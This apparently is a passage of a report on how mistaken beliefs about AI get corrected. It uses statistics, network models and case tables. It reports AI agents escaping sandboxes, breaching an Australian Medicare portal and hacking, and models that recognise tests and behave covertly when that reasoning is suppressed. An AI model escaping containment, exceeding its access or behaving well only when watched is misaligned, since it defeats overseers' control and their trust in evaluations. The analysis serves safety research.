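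California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A danger can be foreseeable to a careful company even if a careless one sincerely overlooks it, so a court could hold OpenAI responsible for a sincere error. There had been some warning in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR assess the risk from agents inside their companies. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents. Other companies' sandboxes also failed, so either the danger was hard to foresee or several companies neglected it.

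OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". After David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence than METR could get, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records.

An incident in Australia raises the question of concealment more directly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have known about the breach during those three months, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its own January incident.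 By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The important date is when someone at OpenAI first recognized the breach, because any delay in reporting it after that was deliberate.

Anthropic's statement about the factor of two is harder to classify. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, which it apparently believed. But the company also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, and it left this out of the version most people read. The doubt mattered because two was the threshold. The estimate looks sincere, but the omission was a mild form of concealment that an insider could have disclosed. In Anthropic's favour, it showed METR the private version and let METR describe the difference.

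Anthropic also wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this claim, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration was real, but it explains only how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. An engineer could easily believe that the misconfiguration was the whole explanation, and a company under scrutiny would have reason to hope that it was.

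The dispute over three dismissed researchers bears on whether OpenAI's employees can correct its errors. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

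Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an inspector something important. Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the investigation, so they can't judge whether the punishment was fair. Whistleblower law might protect some reports to a regulator, but METR is a private organization that OpenAI invited in.

The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, inspectors may have trouble noticing, because employees who keep their doubts to themselves will sound much like employees who have none when interviewed.

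## Which mechanisms correct which errors

An accident exposed OpenAI's error about its sandboxes, and inspectors corrected the public's belief about how fast Anthropic was improving its models. People found the errors in the other six cases by different means. The table compares one main belief from each of the eight cases.

| Belief | Error | How long it lasted | What revised it | Who did the work | Did the correction go wrong? |
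|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers would soon translate well | Capability overestimated | 1954 to 1966 | Tests of quality and cost | A committee with no active researchers in the field | Yes, many readers gave up on the whole field |
| Neural networks had little future | Capability underestimated | 1969 to 2012 | A public contest | Neural network researchers from outside computer vision | No |
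| Language models should grow much faster than their training text | Value of size overestimated | 26 months | New experiments | A rival company | Yes, one of its formulas was faulty |
| SWE-bench measured coding ability | Capability underestimated at first, then errors both ways | 10 months, then 18 and 5 for its successors | Audits of the tasks | OpenAI and outside researchers | Yes, both successors had serious flaws |
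| The AI tools of early 2025 sped up expert programmers | Capability overestimated | About 5 months | A randomized controlled trial | METR | Yes, people applied the result to later tools |
| AI would progress slowly | Capability underestimated | Since at least 2022 | Scored forecasts | The Forecasting Research Institute | No, but most forecasters changed little |
| Only very expensive training could match the leading models | Efficiency underestimated | Until a week after DeepSeek released R1 | A cheaper rival model | DeepSeek and investors | Probably, Nvidia's shares fell too far |
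| OpenAI's sandboxes would contain its agents | Risk underestimated | About 2 months after agents first got round them | A break-in at another company | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Yes, an early repair did not hold |

In every case, somebody compared the belief with an observable result. Argument alone changed few minds, even when it was correct. Bar-Hillel's 1959 report did not stop funding for machine translation, and a reviewer pointed out the weakness in *Perceptrons* 42 years before the ImageNet contest.

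In six of the eight cases, the correction overshot, needed its own correction, or misled people later. Anyone who corrects an error of this kind should probably plan to check the new belief too.

The people who tested a belief sometimes shared it beforehand. METR's researchers expected AI to speed programmers up, but they had chosen a method that could prove them wrong. Whether testers' expectations can affect the result seems to matter more than whether the testers are sceptics.

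The time taken to correct errors also seems to have fallen from decades to months, but the table can't establish this. A list made in 2026 can include an error from 2020 only if people found it within six years, so a recent error as durable as the one about neural networks would not be on it yet.

Somebody found the error in each of these cases, so we cannot tell from them how many errors remain undiscovered. Auditors of a benchmark can sometimes estimate how many remain. If one auditor finds 20 faulty tasks, a colleague finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the colleague caught half of the auditor's 20 and has probably caught about half of all the faults. That implies about 50 in total, about 15 of which neither has found. But auditors who share an assumption tend to find and miss the same faults, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. It is hard to see how anyone could make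 even this rough estimate for the beliefs of a whole field.

### Four conditions for finding an error

Four conditions recur in the cases where people found the error. Somebody could observe an outcome, such as a translation or a finished programming task. The test did not depend on the shared assumption. Somebody had access to the data, and somebody had a reason to look.

Errors lasted longer when people lacked timely results, an independent method, access to the evidence, or a reason to suspect a problem. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the score. The 2020 follow-up to the first scaling laws used the same long warmup as the original, so it confirmed the wrong exponent. METR's readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Users of SWE-Bench Pro had little reason to suspect the test while scores kept rising.

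Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a correction. The forecasts of AI progress had clear outcomes, independent scoring, open data and an institute whose job was to check them, yet most of the forecasters hardly changed their views. A score can show that a forecast was wrong, but forecasters still have to decide which of their other beliefs to change.

### When sharing results spreads an error

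The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) how an honest group can become less reliable when its members share more of what they know, even though sharing would seem to help a group correct a false belief.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only the two with estimates above 0.5 try the new one.

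Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both of them have bad luck. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If everyone hears about both results, they all multiply their odds by

(0.4 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 0.44.

The most hopeful researcher's odds fall from 0.66/0.34 ≈ 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now favour the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of this bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had known only one of the two results, their probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and they would have tried the new treatment again.

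Unlike people in an information cascade, the researchers in Zollman's model share all their evidence, and the error lasts because they stop collecting more. Something similar may have happened to neural networks after 1969, when few people were still working on them and able to produce better results.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, 10,000 times for each arrangement. In one arrangement everyone saw everyone's results, and in another the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The ring settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of unlucky results discouraged only a few people and somebody usually kept testing. It was also slower, because good results spread slowly too.

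*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested Zollman's model with many more settings and found that the ring's advantage held only in a narrow range of them. Zollman had used success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

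Larger groups also gained little from the ring network. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring reached the right answer in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20. Zollman had stated in a footnote that the ranking of the networks stayed the same for any settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but for many settings they found no difference between the networks.

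Hiding results therefore helps mainly when a small group has little data and the options are nearly equal, which is when people most need data. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers should instead require more evidence before dropping a theory, or that some should keep testing the less promising one. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many such methods work for the same reason: they keep several solutions under consideration for a while.

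Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five methods of maintaining a diversity of theories and found that greater accuracy often took far more resources. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that these methods do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works. Zollman's review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), similarly concludes that diversity helps mainly with hard problems.

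Developers can score language models on thousands of tasks, and many people compare the results, so keeping results secret would do little to improve accuracy. Research on whether a model would try to escape human control is closer to Zollman's hard case, because few groups work on it and their results are ambiguous. It may be worth paying a few researchers to keep testing unpopular ideas about this question, but they can still publish what they find.

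### Four errors people may be making now

People may be overestimating or underestimating AI's capability, its risk, or both, and different groups may be wrong in opposite directions. The eight cases suggest which mechanisms could correct each error, though the times given here are rough guesses.

If people overestimate how much AI helps with ordinary work, a controlled trial can show this within months, and companies that pay for the tools have a reason to run one. An audit can show that a benchmark overstates what models can do, but it may come late, as with SWE-bench Verified. Share prices can fall within a day, but they reflect beliefs about who will profit as well as beliefs about capability. The main difficulty is that models change quickly, so a trial's result may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

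One verified success can correct an underestimate of capability in a day, because it proves that a model can do the task. The proofs of 2026 corrected people who had thought AI could not solve a Millennium Prize problem. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, since a better prompt or more time might have produced a success.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability being tested. If a test brings out the ability in that model 90% of the time, a new model's failure is meaningful evidence that it lacks the ability, but the evidence is very weak if the test seldom works on the control. Companies often build such reference models but almost never publish how well their tests work on them. Pfungst had an equivalent control in 1904, because the horse Clever Hans did well under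 the same test conditions when the questioner knew the answer.

Unreleased models are harder to check, since only staff and inspectors can use them. A positive control can also mislead if the new model deliberately does badly and the reference model does not.

Some overestimates of risk can be tested within months. If people fear that a model helps amateurs do something dangerous, researchers can give volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills and let half of them use the model. A general fear of losing control of AI is much harder to test. Precautions can also prevent a mistaken fear from being corrected. If a company withholds a model because it seems dangerous, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. If a competitor released a similar model and no harm followed, that would provide some evidence, but the release would expose the public to the possible danger.

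Underestimates of risk are probably the most worrying of these errors. When a danger causes frequent small failures, incident logs and inspections can reveal it within weeks or months. They could have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's sandboxes before the break-in. But few people profit from looking for such problems, and share prices reflect only a small part of the harm a disaster would do. If a danger causes no small failures beforehand, the disaster itself may be the first clear evidence of it.

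### What a quiet period can show

A company that has never had a disaster may take this as evidence that it is safe. The strength of the evidence depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong. If every independent trial has the same probability p of failing, the probability that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this equals 5%, so

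upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no complications. After 300 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 1%. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to one in a million would take three million trials without a complication.

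If each year counts as one trial, ten years without a disaster rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 26%. (This is the exact figure; the 3/n approximation is slightly too high when n is small.) A decade without an AI disaster therefore gives someone who puts the risk at 2% a year little reason to change their mind.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests, such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests or only 0.5%. If all 520 answers are harmless, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the company is instead choosing between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 1.3. So a test of this size provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

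That assumes 520 independent trials, but many test sets contain variations on a few basic requests. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If there are m versions of each request and their results have correlation ρ, the usual correction is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 requests give only about as much information as 153 independent ones. So the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

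Correlation also matters when a company relies on several layers of safeguards. Suppose three safeguards have each passed 300 tests, and a disaster requires all three to fail at once. If their failures are independent and each fails at most 1% of the time, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million. But one attack might defeat all three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that holds under any dependence between the failures. It counts the 900 separate tests as only 900 tests of the whole system, which gives an upper bound of about 3/900, or one in 300.

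The rule also assumes that the trials are comparable. A new model may have abilities that the old one lacked, so a company can't simply add the old model's clean record to the new model's. The long record behind OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

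Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests, but not whether this changes how they behave. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), provides stronger evidence that it does. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it behaved covertly more often, and when they added such reasoning, it did so less often. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the 3/n bound applies only to its failure rate in tests.

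Records of real use avoid this problem and provide far more trials. But even a million conversations about recipes would give a model hardly any chances to cause a catastrophe. The relevant sample size is the number of times a model could have done serious harm, which companies may find hard to count.

### Would replication or fixed thresholds speed up correction?

Funders could pay people to repeat important studies. In psychology, a large collaboration repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. This is good evidence that organised replication finds errors that ordinary publishing misses. It might work in AI too, since university researchers explained the 2020 scaling-law error with a tiny fraction of the compute that leading models used.

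Funding is needed because, as Hu wrote in a reply to a reader, everyone benefits from a corrected record but almost nobody is rewarded for correcting it. Funders would also have to pay for spreading the results. Hu describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, textbooks and other works had still cited it favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Zollman's review describes one explanation, a model in which a correction spreads only among people who have already heard the false claim.

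An exact replication of a study repeats its mistakes, so funding would probably be most useful if it went to people who design their own test of the same question, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

A company could also decide in advance which result would make it delay a model, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away, as with the ImageNet contest. Kaur shows how to derive such a rule from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the company starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should release the model only when those odds have fallen to 1 to 100. If a safe model would cause harm half as often as an unsafe one, the number of independent trials without harm that the company needs depends on the unsafe model's harm rate.

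| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

At the lowest rate, most companies could not run enough tests and would need another kind of evidence. Knowing this before testing starts is useful, because a company that finds out afterwards will be tempted to present its clean result as proof.

Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier rate of progress gave METR a definite number to check. But METR's estimates fell on both sides of it, so an honest company could have argued for months either that progress had crossed the threshold or that it had not. This is the main weakness of thresholds, which work best when the measurement error is much smaller than the distance between the likely answers. A company that underestimates a danger may also sincerely choose a threshold that is too high.

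### Would organised disagreement help?

Some organisations keep a standing team to argue against the accepted view, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Israeli military intelligence set up such a unit after the surprise attack of 1973, but Israel was caught by surprise again in 2023. This shows that an organisation can have a dissent team and not be persuaded by it, though one failure doesn't show that the unit was useless. Experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more and better ideas in response to someone who really disagreed than to someone playing devil's advocate.

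A simulation suggests what such a team should produce. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled the dispute over whether burning things take in oxygen or release phlogiston, a substance eighteenth-century chemists believed in. The evidence favoured phlogiston at first and then changed. Simulated scientists who held both theories went through a period of doubt, much like the crisis Kuhn described, and switched to oxygen. Those who held only one theory just adjusted the numbers within it.

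In another version, half of the scientists measured the gas that burning took up and half measured the change in weight. Only the weight measurements could distinguish between the theories. The gas group kept favouring phlogiston when the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, but both groups chose oxygen when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory.

A dissent team should probably develop a rival explanation of the evidence and say how likely it thinks that explanation is, instead of only listing objections. Hallgren and colleagues gave their simulated scientists an advantage over real ones by supplying the correct theory at the start. A team inside an AI company would have to think of it first. Stating how confident people are can also spread mistaken confidence, as it does in a cascade.

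OpenAI uses its own models to attack its containment, which makes them a kind of standing dissent team. It is probably a good one, because a successful escape proves that the containment is flawed. A team that argues about long-run risk can't produce equivalent proof.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. The 2023 project on AI risk hardly changed its participants' estimates, but it identified what they disagreed about. Such projects may be more useful for agreeing on a test than for persuading anyone by discussion. If the critics of METR's first productivity trial had helped plan it, METR might have recruited developers with more practice in Cursor, and the critics would have found the result harder to dismiss. The approach is less promising for catastrophic risk, because the two sides can't find a test that would settle much by 2030.

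### The cost of false alarms

Anything that makes people quicker to find errors will also produce false alarms. If a dissent team runs 20 independent tests on a safe model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones when few models are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so about 92% of alarms will be false.

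Acting on an alarm can still be right even when most alarms are false. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a delay is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. After an alarm, the probability is 9/108, or about 8%. But staff who have seen eleven false alarms for each real one may start to ignore them all, so the test would no longer prevent dangerous releases.

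The harm an alarm does also depends on how people respond to it. After ALPAC's report, machine translation in the United States lost most of its funding for some twenty years, a drastic response to a narrow finding. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. If the alarm behind such a pause proves false, the company loses little and can resume where it stopped.

A short pause also leaves time for another test. In the example, a model that failed a second test of the same quality would have a 45% chance of being dangerous, up from 8% after the first. That calculation works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests flag a safe model for the same wrong reason, the second result adds no evidence.
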